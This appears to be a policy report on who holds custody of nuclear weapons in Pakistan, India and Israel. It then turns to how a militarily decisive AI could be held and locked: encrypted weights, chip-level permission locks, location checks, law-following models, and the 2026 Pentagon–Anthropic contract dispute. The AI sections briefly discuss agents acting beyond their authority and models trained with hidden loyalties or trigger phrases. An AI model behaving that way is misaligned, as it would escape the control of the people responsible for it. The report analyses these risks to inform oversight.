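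In peacetime the division's own security force guards the warheads, while missile and aircraft units train in their garrisons without them. Samar Mubarakmand, a former head of Pakistan's missile-development complex, said in 2013 that each warhead was kept in three or four parts, each in a different place. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) reports his claim and estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that the arsenal has about 170 warheads. Storing the parts separately makes theft and accidents less likely. But the same military organisation holds all the parts, so no civilian can stop a weapon's assembly by withholding one, as the AEC could with its capsules.

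Khan thinks the warheads "likely have some codes" built in at assembly. The Strategic Plans Division would release the codes once the Authority had ordered a strike, and two or three people would have to act together to carry out the order. He doubts that Pakistan's locks match the American or Soviet ones. He may say "likely" more out of a former insider's discretion than real doubt, but nobody outside Pakistan has confirmed that the codes exist. If they work as he describes, they would stop a thief or a field unit acting alone, but would do much less to stop the division itself, which has both the warheads and the codes.

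### Short-range weapons

Pakistan's peacetime arrangements are fairly cautious, and most foreign worries are about what would happen in a war. India has a much larger army, and in the 2000s its planners considered a fast conventional attack, called Cold Start, that would end before Pakistan resorted to nuclear weapons. General Khalid Kidwai, who headed the Strategic Plans Division for its first fifteen years, said Pakistan expected eight or nine Indian brigades to cross the border within two to four days. In 2011 Pakistan introduced the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of 60 to 70 kilometres, to deter such an attack.

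To hit an invading force, the Nasr missile has to be close to the front, where enemy aircraft could destroy it and enemy troops could capture it. Khan sets out three ways to handle such weapons in a crisis. Pakistan could send them out complete, with instructions for commanders who lost contact with the centre. It could send the parts out separately and assemble them on orders from the Authority, or it could leave everything in storage. He considers the second option highly unlikely because a surprise attack could come before the weapons were assembled. The third is the safest, but it would weaken the threat the missile is meant to pose.

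That leaves the first option, which Khan calls partial predelegation. Pakistani officials insist that the Authority would keep central control of every weapon throughout a war, but Khan expects that if Indian forces were breaking through, making sure the weapons worked would "likely trump" preventing unauthorised use. Khan is describing advance permission for field commanders who physically hold the weapons, possibly within range of Indian artillery, whereas Eisenhower gave it only to very senior commanders.

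The Pentagon reportedly drew up plans to seize Pakistan's nuclear weapons if the government lost control of them, and American officials became more worried after the short-range weapons appeared. The Defense Intelligence Agency has since sounded calmer. Kristensen and colleagues point out that its 2025 assessment did not mention security risks from the short-range weapons. The omission may mean that Pakistan's safeguards have improved, or only that the agency had other priorities that year.

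A brief war in May 2025 tested the system a little. India struck several Pakistani bases, including some with aircraft that may have nuclear roles. On 10 May Pakistan's prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the National Command Authority, but the defence minister told a television interviewer that no meeting had taken place. Announcing a meeting can warn India even if the meeting never happens, so the reports are poor evidence of who was making decisions.

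### The 27th Amendment

Six months after that war, Pakistan reorganised its high command. Under the 27th Amendment to the constitution, in force from 13 November 2025, the army chief is also Chief of Defence Forces, above the heads of the navy and air force. Field Marshal Asim Munir became the first to hold both posts. The amendment abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, who had overseen the Strategic Plans Division, and created the post of Commander of the National Strategic Command.

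The amended article does not mention nuclear weapons or who may order their use. Those rules are in the National Command Authority Act, which still referred to the chairman for nine months after that post ceased to exist. In August 2026 the National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* replaced the chairman with the army chief throughout the Act, added the strategic commander as a member, and backdated both changes to the previous November. The table combines these laws with the earlier rules as Khan describes them.

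| | Before November 2025 | Under the new laws |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the National Command Authority | Prime minister | Prime minister |
| Senior officer managing nuclear forces | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee | Commander of the National Strategic Command |
| His service | Any, though always the army since 1997 | Army |
| Who chooses him | President, on the prime minister's advice | Prime minister, on the army chief's recommendation |
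| Officers to whom the prime minister may delegate the Authority's powers | The chairman or the head of the Strategic Plans Division | The army chief or the head of the Strategic Plans Division |

A civilian still chairs the body that authorises nuclear use in Pakistan. IANS's *Pakistan's nuclear posturing continues to raise serious security concerns* (2026), from an Indian news agency, repeats a claim that Pakistan is now the only nuclear state to entrust nuclear use to one military officer. The law does not go that far, but the change shown in the last row of the table brings Pakistan closer to it. The prime minister has always been able to delegate the Authority's powers to an officer, and the wording Khan quotes, "all or some", makes no exception for ordering a strike. The officer who could receive those powers is now also the most powerful man in the country.

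A second law, the Gazette of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026), may matter as much. It gives the army chief operational command of all the armed forces and overrides any conflicting law. It makes him responsible to the federal government, but has no clause protecting the National Command Authority's control of nuclear forces if that control conflicts with the Act. According to The Express Tribune's *Parliament passes Defence Forces Act* (2026), both houses passed the two bills on 20 August from a supplementary agenda, which left little time to raise the issue.

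The prime minister also has less power over the officers than the appointment rules suggest. He can appoint as strategic commander only an officer the army chief has recommended. The National Assembly's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* sets a three-year term for the commander, allows extensions on the army chief's recommendation, and bars any court from reviewing them. Removing Field Marshal Munir himself would take a two-thirds vote in parliament, according to *Pakistan Army*, a briefing by the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA), while a simple majority of the National Assembly can remove the prime minister. Pakistani law now gives the field marshal the kind of protection against dismissal that American law in 1946 gave the civilian commissioners who held the bombs.

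In practice, the changes moved control from a joint headquarters to the army's headquarters. According to South Asian Voices, an online magazine, the new commander brings the nuclear forces of all three services under one command and reports to the army chief. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) concludes that Munir has full command of the Strategic Plans Division. Civilians lost little because they already had little real power. The navy and air force lost more, since an officer from either could in principle have become chairman.

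The post of strategic commander stayed empty for eight months. The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026) reported that the prime minister appointed General Aamer Raza, the army's chief of general staff, to the post on 24 July 2026. The Quint's *Pakistan military restructure puts nuclear command under tight control* reported that Raza had never served in the Strategic Plans Division or the army's nuclear force. His selection suggests that Munir preferred a trusted senior officer to a nuclear specialist. The government has not explained how Raza's command and the division will share custody of the warheads.

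### India's divided weapons

India's leaders kept the bomb away from soldiers. The Department of Atomic Energy, which answers directly to the prime minister, produced the plutonium and made the cores. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the defence ministry's research agency, built the rest of the warhead. Prime ministers made the main decisions with a few advisers and scientists. For India's five nuclear tests in May 1998, army engineers prepared the shafts and an air force transport flew the cores from Mumbai. But scientists looked after the devices, and the service chiefs learned of the tests only shortly beforehand.

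The same division continued after the tests. In *Managing India's Nuclear Forces* (2012), Verghese Koithara, a retired vice admiral, described a system in which the atomic scientists kept the cores, DRDO kept the other warhead components and the services kept the missiles and aircraft, so all three had to cooperate to prepare a weapon. This was a stricter division than the American one of 1950, when the military needed the cooperation of only one outsider, the AEC's custodian.

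Koithara argued that this arrangement gave scientists too much influence over operations and that the officers who would have to use the weapons knew too little about them, much as General Nichols had complained in 1948. India could tolerate the delay better than the United States because it had promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so it needed to be able to retaliate, but not within minutes. In 2001 Ashley Tellis, an Indian-born American analyst, called this posture of separately stored parts under civilian control a "force-in-being".

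India's government published its nuclear doctrine in January 2003. Only the Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, can authorise a nuclear attack. The national security adviser chairs an Executive Council, which advises the Political Council and carries out its orders. A Strategic Forces Command, under a senior officer, manages the missiles and aircraft and would conduct the attack. The government also mentioned alternative chains of command for retaliation but did not say who was in them. In 2013 Shyam Saran, who chaired the government's National Security Advisory Board, said that two people had to be present for access to weapons and delivery systems, and that a separate safety authority reviewed storage and transfer.

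All this rests on cabinet decisions. An article in Indian Defence Review argues that India should set out the lines of authority in an act of parliament, partly so that people could establish responsibility after an accident. It blames the lack of such a law on a habit of avoiding written records that goes back to the first test, in 1974. Kanwal left custody, a particularly delicate subject, out of *Command and Control of Nuclear Weapons in India* because the civil-military questions it raised needed separate treatment.

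### Canisters and submarines

Two technologies are making India's division of custody harder to keep. The first is the canister, a sealed tube that protects a missile in storage and also launches it. Crews can move the missile by road and fire it quickly, but they cannot easily open the tube to add a warhead. If the warhead goes in at the factory, the unit that has the missile has a complete weapon, as American units did once their warheads had sealed cores.

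India's World's *Is India Putting Nuclear Warheads to Sea?* summarises the political scientist Vipin Narang's 2018 argument that the picture of India's nuclear force as disassembled "may no longer be accurate". He cited DRDO's statement that crews could launch its canistered Agni-V missile "from anywhere at anytime", and a video of a 2015 test in which the seal stayed intact until launch. Narang was right to be cautious, because a test missile carries no live warhead. The video proves that the missile can be launched without anyone opening the canister first, but it cannot show what operational canisters contain.

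There is less doubt that missile submarines carry their warheads on patrol. Submarines are useful for retaliation because an enemy cannot find them, and a boat that had to return to port in a crisis to collect its warheads would lose that advantage. India announced the first deterrence patrol of its missile submarine *Arihant* in November 2018. An unnamed former admiral told an Indian news site that the boat had carried nuclear-armed missiles, but the government did not confirm this.

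The latest estimate supports him. In June 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted 12 of India's roughly 190 warheads as deployed and the other 178 as stored, according to Outlook Business' *India's nuclear arsenal expands, 12 warheads deployed for first time* (2026). SIPRI had counted the whole arsenal as stored in every earlier year. Kristensen and Korda add in SIPRI's chapter *World nuclear forces* (2026) that India may occasionally have put warheads on high alert. *Arihant* can carry 12 short-range missiles, so the estimate may represent one boat's full load.

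Indian analysts have warned against reading too much into the figure. CAPSS (2026), a paper from an Indian air-power institute, quotes SIPRI's wording that India "may have started" to deploy a small number of warheads on a single submarine making occasional patrols. According to the paper, news reports confuse weapons ready for immediate use with the normal operation of a submarine. Still, regular armed patrols have become more likely, because India reportedly commissioned a third missile submarine, *Aridhaman*, on 3 April 2026. Three is the minimum for keeping one always at sea, according to the Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026).

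If the estimate is right, the navy physically holds about 6 per cent of India's warheads for part of the year. The American armed forces reached a similar share in about 1954 and held a third of the American stockpile a year later. India is unlikely to transfer warheads to its military that fast, since it builds far fewer weapons and its land-based warheads seem to remain in storage. The Political Council would still have to order an attack, but the crew receiving the order would already have everything needed to carry it out, unless the missiles have coded locks that the crew cannot open alone. India has not said whether the missiles have such locks.

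### Israel's silence

Israel refuses to say whether it has nuclear weapons, but outsiders estimate that it has about 90. It usually says it will not be the first to "introduce" them into the Middle East. In 1969 Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding with President Nixon that Israel would neither test nor declare its weapons, and the United States would stop pressing Israel to give them up. Military censors still restrict what Israelis can publish. As a result, no public law specifies who has custody of the weapons, and most of what outsiders know comes from interviews with retired officials.

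Cohen's *Israel and the Bomb* (1998) and *The Worst-Kept Secret* (2010) describe a programme that developed outside the army. David Ben-Gurion, the prime minister and defence minister, ran it through a few trusted officials, above all Shimon Peres. French engineers helped build the Dimona reactor, and Rafael, a defence ministry body that developed weapons, worked on the bomb. In 1962 Peres and the former chief of staff Moshe Dayan wanted to build Israel's defence around advanced weapons. Two other former commanders, Yigal Allon and Israel Galili, argued for relying on tanks and aircraft, and Ben-Gurion largely accepted their view. The Israeli army therefore never came to depend on nuclear weapons the way American forces in the Pacific had by 1958.

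In 1966 Prime Minister Levi Eshkol moved the Israel Atomic Energy Commission into his own office and became its chairman. Cohen believes that civilian organisations have kept the nuclear devices since then, separately from the military units that would deliver them. He and others report that both the prime minister and the defence minister must agree to an order to use them. That would be a stronger rule than the American one, but several Israeli prime ministers, including Ben-Gurion, Yitzhak Rabin and Benjamin Netanyahu, have held both offices at once. During those periods the rule would have provided no check on the prime minister unless some other official also had to agree.

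### May 1967

In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into the Sinai desert, and many Israelis feared destruction. Munya Mardor, the head of Rafael, later wrote in guarded language that his teams assembled and tested a new weapon system that month. Cohen takes this to mean that Israel put together its first nuclear devices, probably two.

Yitzhak Yaakov, who was a colonel in charge of military research in 1967, told Cohen about a plan to set off a nuclear device on a mountain in eastern Sinai. The interviews took place in 1999 and 2000, and the Wilson Center in Washington published them in 2017. Under the plan, paratroopers would distract the Egyptian forces nearby while helicopters landed the device and a small team. The explosion was meant to frighten Egypt without destroying a city. Yaakov flew out to inspect the site with Israel Dostrovsky, the civilian scientist who directed the Atomic Energy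 Commission, but they turned back when Egyptian aircraft took off. The plan required orders from the prime minister and the chief of staff, who never gave them. Israel attacked with conventional forces on 5 June and won within six days.

Much of this depends on one man's memory after three decades, though Mardor's account and a passage in Peres's memoirs are consistent with it. Peres wrote that Dayan, the new defence minister, turned down a proposal of his that would have deterred the Arabs and prevented the war. Cohen thinks he meant a nuclear demonstration. If Cohen is right, Peres, a civilian, proposed the demonstration and Dayan, a former general, rejected it.

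### Dayan's proposal in 1973

Six years later, Dayan raised the idea. It was 7 October 1973, the second day of a surprise attack by Egypt and Syria, and he thought Israel might be close to defeat. Arnan Azaryahu, a close aide to Galili, described what followed in a 2008 interview with Cohen. By his account, at the end of a meeting in Meir's office, after the chief of staff had left, Dayan asked her to let Shalhevet Freier, the director of the Atomic Energy Commission, begin preparing a nuclear demonstration. If Israel later decided to go ahead, it could then act in minutes instead of losing half a day. Galili and Allon objected, and Meir told Dayan to forget it.

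Azaryahu was not in the room. He heard the story from Galili, who had opposed Dayan on nuclear policy since 1962, and told it to Cohen 35 years later. Even if he remembered it accurately, asking to shorten the preparations is a smaller step than asking to explode a bomb, though in a panic the first could easily have led to the second.

Older accounts are more dramatic and rest on weaker evidence. *Time* reported in 1976 that Israel had assembled 13 bombs during the war. In *The Samson Option* (1991), the journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that Israel had armed its weapons partly to force the United States to send supplies. In 2013, Cohen and several colleagues at CNA, an American research organisation, examined these claims and concluded that Israel probably took some precautions with its missiles, which American intelligence noticed. They found no good evidence of nuclear blackmail.

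According to Azaryahu, custody made a difference in 1973. Dayan, the defence minister, could give orders to the armed forces, but a civilian agency held the devices, and its director needed permission from Meir, the prime minister. Dayan therefore had to ask her in front of two ministers who disagreed with him. The records of the American crises contain no comparable moment. The Israeli arrangement would not have restrained Meir herself, however, because she could have ordered the weapons released, as an American president could.

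### Politics first, readiness later

In all three countries, control of the weapons went to whoever was already strongest when the programme began. Pakistan's army was the most powerful institution in the state. India's politicians had kept officers out of policy since independence and trusted scientists who reported directly to them. Ben-Gurion built Israel's programme through his own officials. Peter Feaver suggested in a 1992 article that command systems in new nuclear states would depend on relations between civilians and soldiers and on how quickly the states needed to be able to fire.

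The timing suggests that politics explains who first got custody better than military need does. Pakistan's army took over the programme in 1977, more than twenty years before India began planning for limited war and more than thirty before the Nasr. Military need might still explain the overall pattern just as well as politics. Pakistan is weaker than India and could lose a war quickly, so it has more reason to give its army usable weapons. Khan himself argues that India's conventional superiority allows it a more relaxed posture.

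The need to keep weapons ready for use explains the later changes better. India's politicians control the armed forces as firmly as they did in 1998, yet a submarine crew now probably has complete weapons, because a submarine cannot deter an attack without them. Foreign analysts think Israel's German-built submarines can carry nuclear cruise missiles. If they carry them on patrol, Israeli naval officers also have custody of nuclear warheads.

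Military custody has not made Pakistan's arsenal the most ready for use of the three arsenals in peacetime. SIPRI counts none of Pakistan's 170 warheads as deployed. An army that controls the storage sites, the codes and the planning can keep its warheads disassembled because it doesn't need anyone else's permission to assemble them.

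## What would it mean to hold a militarily decisive AI, and could it be locked?

Custody of a militarily decisive AI would mean having its model weights, enough computing power to run them and staff who can retrain it. Several organisations could have all of this at once, because the weights are a computer file and a copy works as well as the original. Engineers and lawyers have proposed locks for AI, some of which resemble the permissive action links (PALs) on nuclear weapons. However, the strongest of the proposed locks were still only designs in late 2026.

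### What there is to hold

Nobody knows what form a militarily decisive AI would take. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe two levels of advantage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance itself, perhaps by locating rivals' submarines or stopping their missiles. They also expect that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would speed up every later military invention.

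The AI's form matters for custody. An AI that finds submarines is of little military use to a company without torpedoes, so the armed forces would control part of the weapon even if civilians kept the model. An AI that attacks computer networks might need little more than a connection to them, so whoever could run it would have the whole weapon, like the holder of a sealed-pit bomb.

Weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. The 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* gives estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Training costs have risen since, which makes finished weights even more worth stealing.

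The chips that run the weights are much harder to copy. Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced AI chips to uranium, a scarce material that governments could track and restrict in the nuclear age.

The staff's knowledge is the hardest part of a militarily decisive AI to lock away. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that an organisation can keep its weights on a few secure servers, but that its methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match a model two years later with an eighth of the computing power. An army that seized the weights and chips but lost the researchers would therefore lose its lead as rivals'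 methods improved.

### A company, a cloud firm and a command

Suppose a company trains a model, a cloud firm hosts a copy on a classified network with no outside connection, and a military command uses it there. The copy's weights are not encrypted. The table shows what each party would have.

| | Custody | Use authority | Physical ability to use without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | The original weights, any copies on its commercial service, and the staff who can retrain the model | May set conditions in its contract, but cannot order a military operation | Can run its own copy on its own or rented chips, but cannot reach the classified copy |
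| Cloud firm | The chips, and the classified copy stored on them | None | Its administrators could run, copy or shut down the classified model |
| Military command | Its own data, and the weapons and networks that the model connects to | May set the model's tasks, within orders from the president and the Secretary of Defense | Can give the model forbidden tasks for as long as the service runs |

At Site Baker in 1950, the AEC's custodian could stop everyone else from using the bombs by keeping the nuclear capsules. Nobody in this example has that power. The company cannot recall the classified copy, and the command cannot stop the company from running the original. The cloud firm can cut off the command, but only until the command finds another copy and other chips. If the command took over the data centre, it would gain custody of one copy, but the others would still have theirs.

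The company's best source of influence would be its ability to refuse to supply the next model. Without new models, the command would fall behind unless it had its own researchers. That influence would take months to have an effect, so it would help little in a crisis lasting a few days.

Use authority would also work differently for AI. A president can insist on approving every nuclear strike because none has been ordered since 1945. A command might give an AI thousands of tasks a day, and no president could approve each one. The president would have to rely mostly on standing permissions that set out who may give the AI tasks, what kinds of task it may do, and which weapons and networks it may access. Eisenhower delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in emergencies, but with AI, delegation would be routine. A president could still require personal approval for a few kinds of task, such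 as an attack on another country's power grid.

### Where the comparison with a bomb breaks down

Because model weights are easy to copy, it is harder for a custodian to account for them. When six warheads left Minot by mistake, a count of the warheads in storage could in principle have revealed that they were missing. A count would not reveal the theft of a model if the thief took a copy and left the original in place. Copying also makes a transfer of weights hard to reverse, since the recipient can return them and keep a copy. Truman could have taken his nine bombs back from Guam and known that the Air Force no longer had them.

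The government also had little reason to take bombs out of storage until it needed them, whereas a powerful model could earn money continuously by writing software or helping with research, which is why private companies pay for most AI development. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 60 specialists that February, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion. A government that put the best model under exclusive military control would lose the model's civilian benefits and would probably have to compensate the company for lost business. Congress did not face these losses in 1946 because there was no civilian nuclear industry to shut down.

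A model also goes out of date far sooner than a bomb. An AI that was decisive in January might be ordinary by December, so a custodian who only guarded it would soon hold something of little military value. This strengthens Norris Bradbury's argument that the people who look after a weapon should be able to improve it. Most of the people who can improve AI models work for companies.

The three-way distinction assumes that custody, authority and ability all belong to people. Unlike a bomb, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, can choose its own steps towards a goal. An agent with access to weapons or networks would have some physical ability to use them, even if nobody had given it the authority. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) warns that even a brief loss of control could be catastrophic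 in a military setting, and that states may still feel forced to deploy such systems quickly to keep up with rivals.

Finally, training can give a model loyalties that its holder cannot see. Someone involved in the training might make the model favour one person's interests, or behave differently when it meets a particular phrase. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, and nobody can find such a loyalty by reading them. Ukraine knew in 1991 that it could not fire the Soviet warheads on its soil, but the holder of a compromised model might believe that it had full control until the model acted for someone else. Petrie and colleagues report that private firms are working on ways to show customers that nobody has added a hidden response to a model during later training, though this would help only if the original model was sound.

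### Encrypted weights

A copy of the weights is useless to a thief if it is encrypted and he does not have the key. The difficulty comes when the model runs, because the chips must decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by a security firm and an AI company, describes how to protect them at that point:

1. The hardware sets aside a sealed area of memory that even the computer's operating system cannot read.
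2. It measures the software loaded there and signs a record of the result with a secret key.
3. A separate key service checks that the record matches the approved software.
4. If it does, the service allows decryption of the weights, but only inside the sealed area.

Whoever runs the key service is in much the same position as the holder of a PAL code. A government could have a civilian office run it. The military command would then have the building, the chips and the encrypted weights, but could not start the model without the office's approval. This is the closest parallel to the AEC's capsules, and it would work within seconds. It would be weaker against a model that was already running, unless approval had to be renewed at regular intervals.

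The method can also restrain the company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a company that owns a dangerous model might seal the weights from the start of training, so that its own staff never had direct access to them. A company that did this with a militarily decisive model would own it but could not take the weights elsewhere.

Parts of this system can already be bought or rented. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computers with sealed areas, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, has one built in. According to Petrie and colleagues, in April 2025 the protection did not yet cover work spread across several AI chips, as large models require, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would cover it.

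Protection against the most capable states takes much more. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, defined five levels of security for model weights, the highest meant to withstand theft attempts by such states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that builders could now use proven technology to reach that level in data centres that run finished models but do not train new ones, and it recommends such centres for national security. Official guidance is less advanced. The *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) from NIST, the American standards agency, was still a first public draft in July.

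Such a data centre is less flexible. RAND lists its constraints as limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. A military command that needed a new model every few months, and needed it connected to forces around the world, would find all three hard to accept.

A more basic objection is that encryption protects a model from thieves but does little to control authorised users. The same technology can hide a user's questions and the model's answers from both the company and the host. If the military insisted on that secrecy, as it probably would, the civilian office with the key could switch the model on or off but could not see how the military was using it. The AEC's custodians had a milder form of this limitation, since they could withhold a capsule but had no say over the target.

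### Chips that need permission

Petrie and colleagues, in work commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, propose building the lock into every advanced AI chip. They call the result a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. A tamper-proof case would contain the AI chip and a second, simpler processor that handles all data entering or leaving the chip. The second processor could enforce rules, for example by blocking large jobs that lack a current licence or by letting a model's weights leave only in a form that certain approved chips could decrypt. If somebody tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

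The chip's owner might set the rules alone, or a group of states might have to sign any change to them and approve each large new training run. Within one country, a government could use the same method to divide control among, say, the president, a cabinet secretary, a legislative leader, a judge and the company.

A group can be safer than a single key holder without being harder to reach. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that any three of five key holders can give permission, and that each has a 95 per cent chance of being reachable in an emergency and a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to a bad request. At least three will be reachable about 99.9 per cent of the time, and three or more will agree to the bad request less than 1 per cent of the time. This assumes that the five decide independently, which they would not if the president could dismiss four of them. Eisenhower's advance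 permissions, by contrast, improved the chance of a response only by adding people who could each act alone. The group would also take longer to decide than one person, which could matter if an AI attack unfolded in minutes.

In 2025 all this was a proposal. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers new chip designs, additions to existing chips and changes to their software. One shortcut would use the part that connects a server to its network as the second processor. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect that strong physical security and reliable checks could take several years to develop and that early versions may be less secure.

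A state that makes its own chips could leave an agreement by producing some without the lock. The lock also cannot detect how people use a model's results. A model that searches a computer system for weaknesses does the same calculations whether its user means to fix them or exploit them. A rule that allowed only civilian work would therefore fail in the area where an AI might be most decisive.

Their estimate of when states would keep to such an agreement rests on optimistic assumptions. They calculate that it would be stable if cheating gives at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, developing AI without coordination carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and victory is no more than about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. Even then the margin is narrow. In a simplified calculation where losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating is worth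 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, against 1 for keeping the agreement. A government that thought victory twice as good as the existing balance would value cheating at 1.35 and would probably cheat.

Armed forces would probably object, as General Lemnitzer did to PALs, that a lock could disarm them if an attack cut their communications. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update every three months, so a command under siege could lose its AI if a signature did not arrive. A longer interval would reduce that danger but give anyone who seized the chips more time to use them.

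### Location checks

A more modest device would show where chips are without controlling what they do. A trusted computer sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 3,000 kilometres in a hundredth of a second. If the reply arrives within that time, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel there and back. Several such computers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

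The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require checks on advanced American chips sent abroad, mainly to stop smuggling to China. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose between timed signals, inspections and other methods. By July the bill was likely to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026). Congress was still considering the Act in November.

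The manufacturers' trade association called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia's public concern is losing the trust of foreign customers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that a tracking feature could make chips less secure.

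For custody, the larger problem is that the bill would not lock anything. It states that it does not require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes this passage in the bill's defence. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft also put off stronger measures, such as slowing chips down remotely, until after a feasibility study. Foster's earlier plan, reported in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, was a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which would have been much closer to a PAL.

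Location checks therefore cover only one part of custody, accounting, and only for chips abroad. They would help a government find out that a rival had acquired a large number of American chips, but they would not show which American official or officer was using the chips at home.

### Models that refuse unlawful orders

Like PALs, none of these locks restrains a person who has the key and gives a bad order. Training a model to refuse illegal orders would address that problem directly. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in government should serve their users loyally but only within the law. They call agents without that limit "AI henchmen", and fear that a government staffed by them would be much more prone to tyranny, because henchmen would not refuse illegal orders as human officials sometimes do.

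O'Keefe and colleagues draw on existing law. American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president, and an ordinary employee or agent has no duty to carry out an illegal instruction. The law enforces such limits partly through punishment, which works badly for AI because it has no career or liberty to lose. Punishing the officials who gave the order is also difficult, because legal immunities often protect them. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want developers to build obedience to the law into the system. Nobody would need to translate each law into computer code, as earlier scholars assumed, because current models can read statutes and reason about them.

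*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law before giving them official power. In 2025, AI companies were already instructing their agents to follow the law, but getting agents to do so reliably is still a research problem. More than forty scholars met that August to work on it, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without claiming that they agreed.

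One objection is that lawmakers wrote the law for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many offences depend on what a person intended, which is hard to apply to a machine, and that acts that are harmless when one person does them may do great damage when billions of agents do them very fast. Whether a military attack is lawful may also depend on secret intelligence or on a constitutional question that no court has settled, such as how far a president may go without Congress. A model that refused whenever it was unsure would be unreliable in a war, and one that accepted the government's legal opinion would refuse very little. Even a model that judged legality perfectly would carry out a reckless order if it was lawful, and under current American law that could include a nuclear first strike.

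The technique also resembles hidden loyalties, because both involve training a model to disobey the person in charge of it. But a government can publish the laws it wants a model to follow and let outsiders test whether it does. Commanders would need to know in advance which orders a model would refuse, or they might find out in battle.

Above all, retraining a model can remove behaviour it was trained to show. An organisation that could read the weights and had enough chips and skilled staff could produce a version that obeyed every order. In the example of the company, the cloud firm and the command, the company could already do this, and the command could if it obtained the weights and hired the people. A duty to refuse would be a lasting check on the armed forces only if somebody outside them controlled the retraining.

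## Who decides today how the US armed forces may use frontier AI?

The Defense Department decides, within the limits of the law and its contracts with AI companies. In 2026 it tried to remove any contract limits stricter than the law. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two restrictions. The department declared the company a risk to its supply chain and moved most of its classified work to rival companies' models. All the AI companies, including Anthropic, kept the original weights of their models throughout.

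### The ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, used special versions named Claude Gov through other contractors' platforms. Anthropic's usage policy allowed the department to use them for analysing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the arrangement. Anthropic handed each finished model to the department or a main contractor, and after that it could not see the military's requests, change the model or shut it down. Both sides therefore had the model's weights, and the department could have broken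 the policy without the company's knowledge.

In July 2025 the department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for military use. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of these contracts by suing the government. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to advise on the department's AI strategy and could receive briefings on its missions and plans in return. The department had therefore invited private firms to help shape its AI policy before it objected to one of them setting limits.

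That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to agree.

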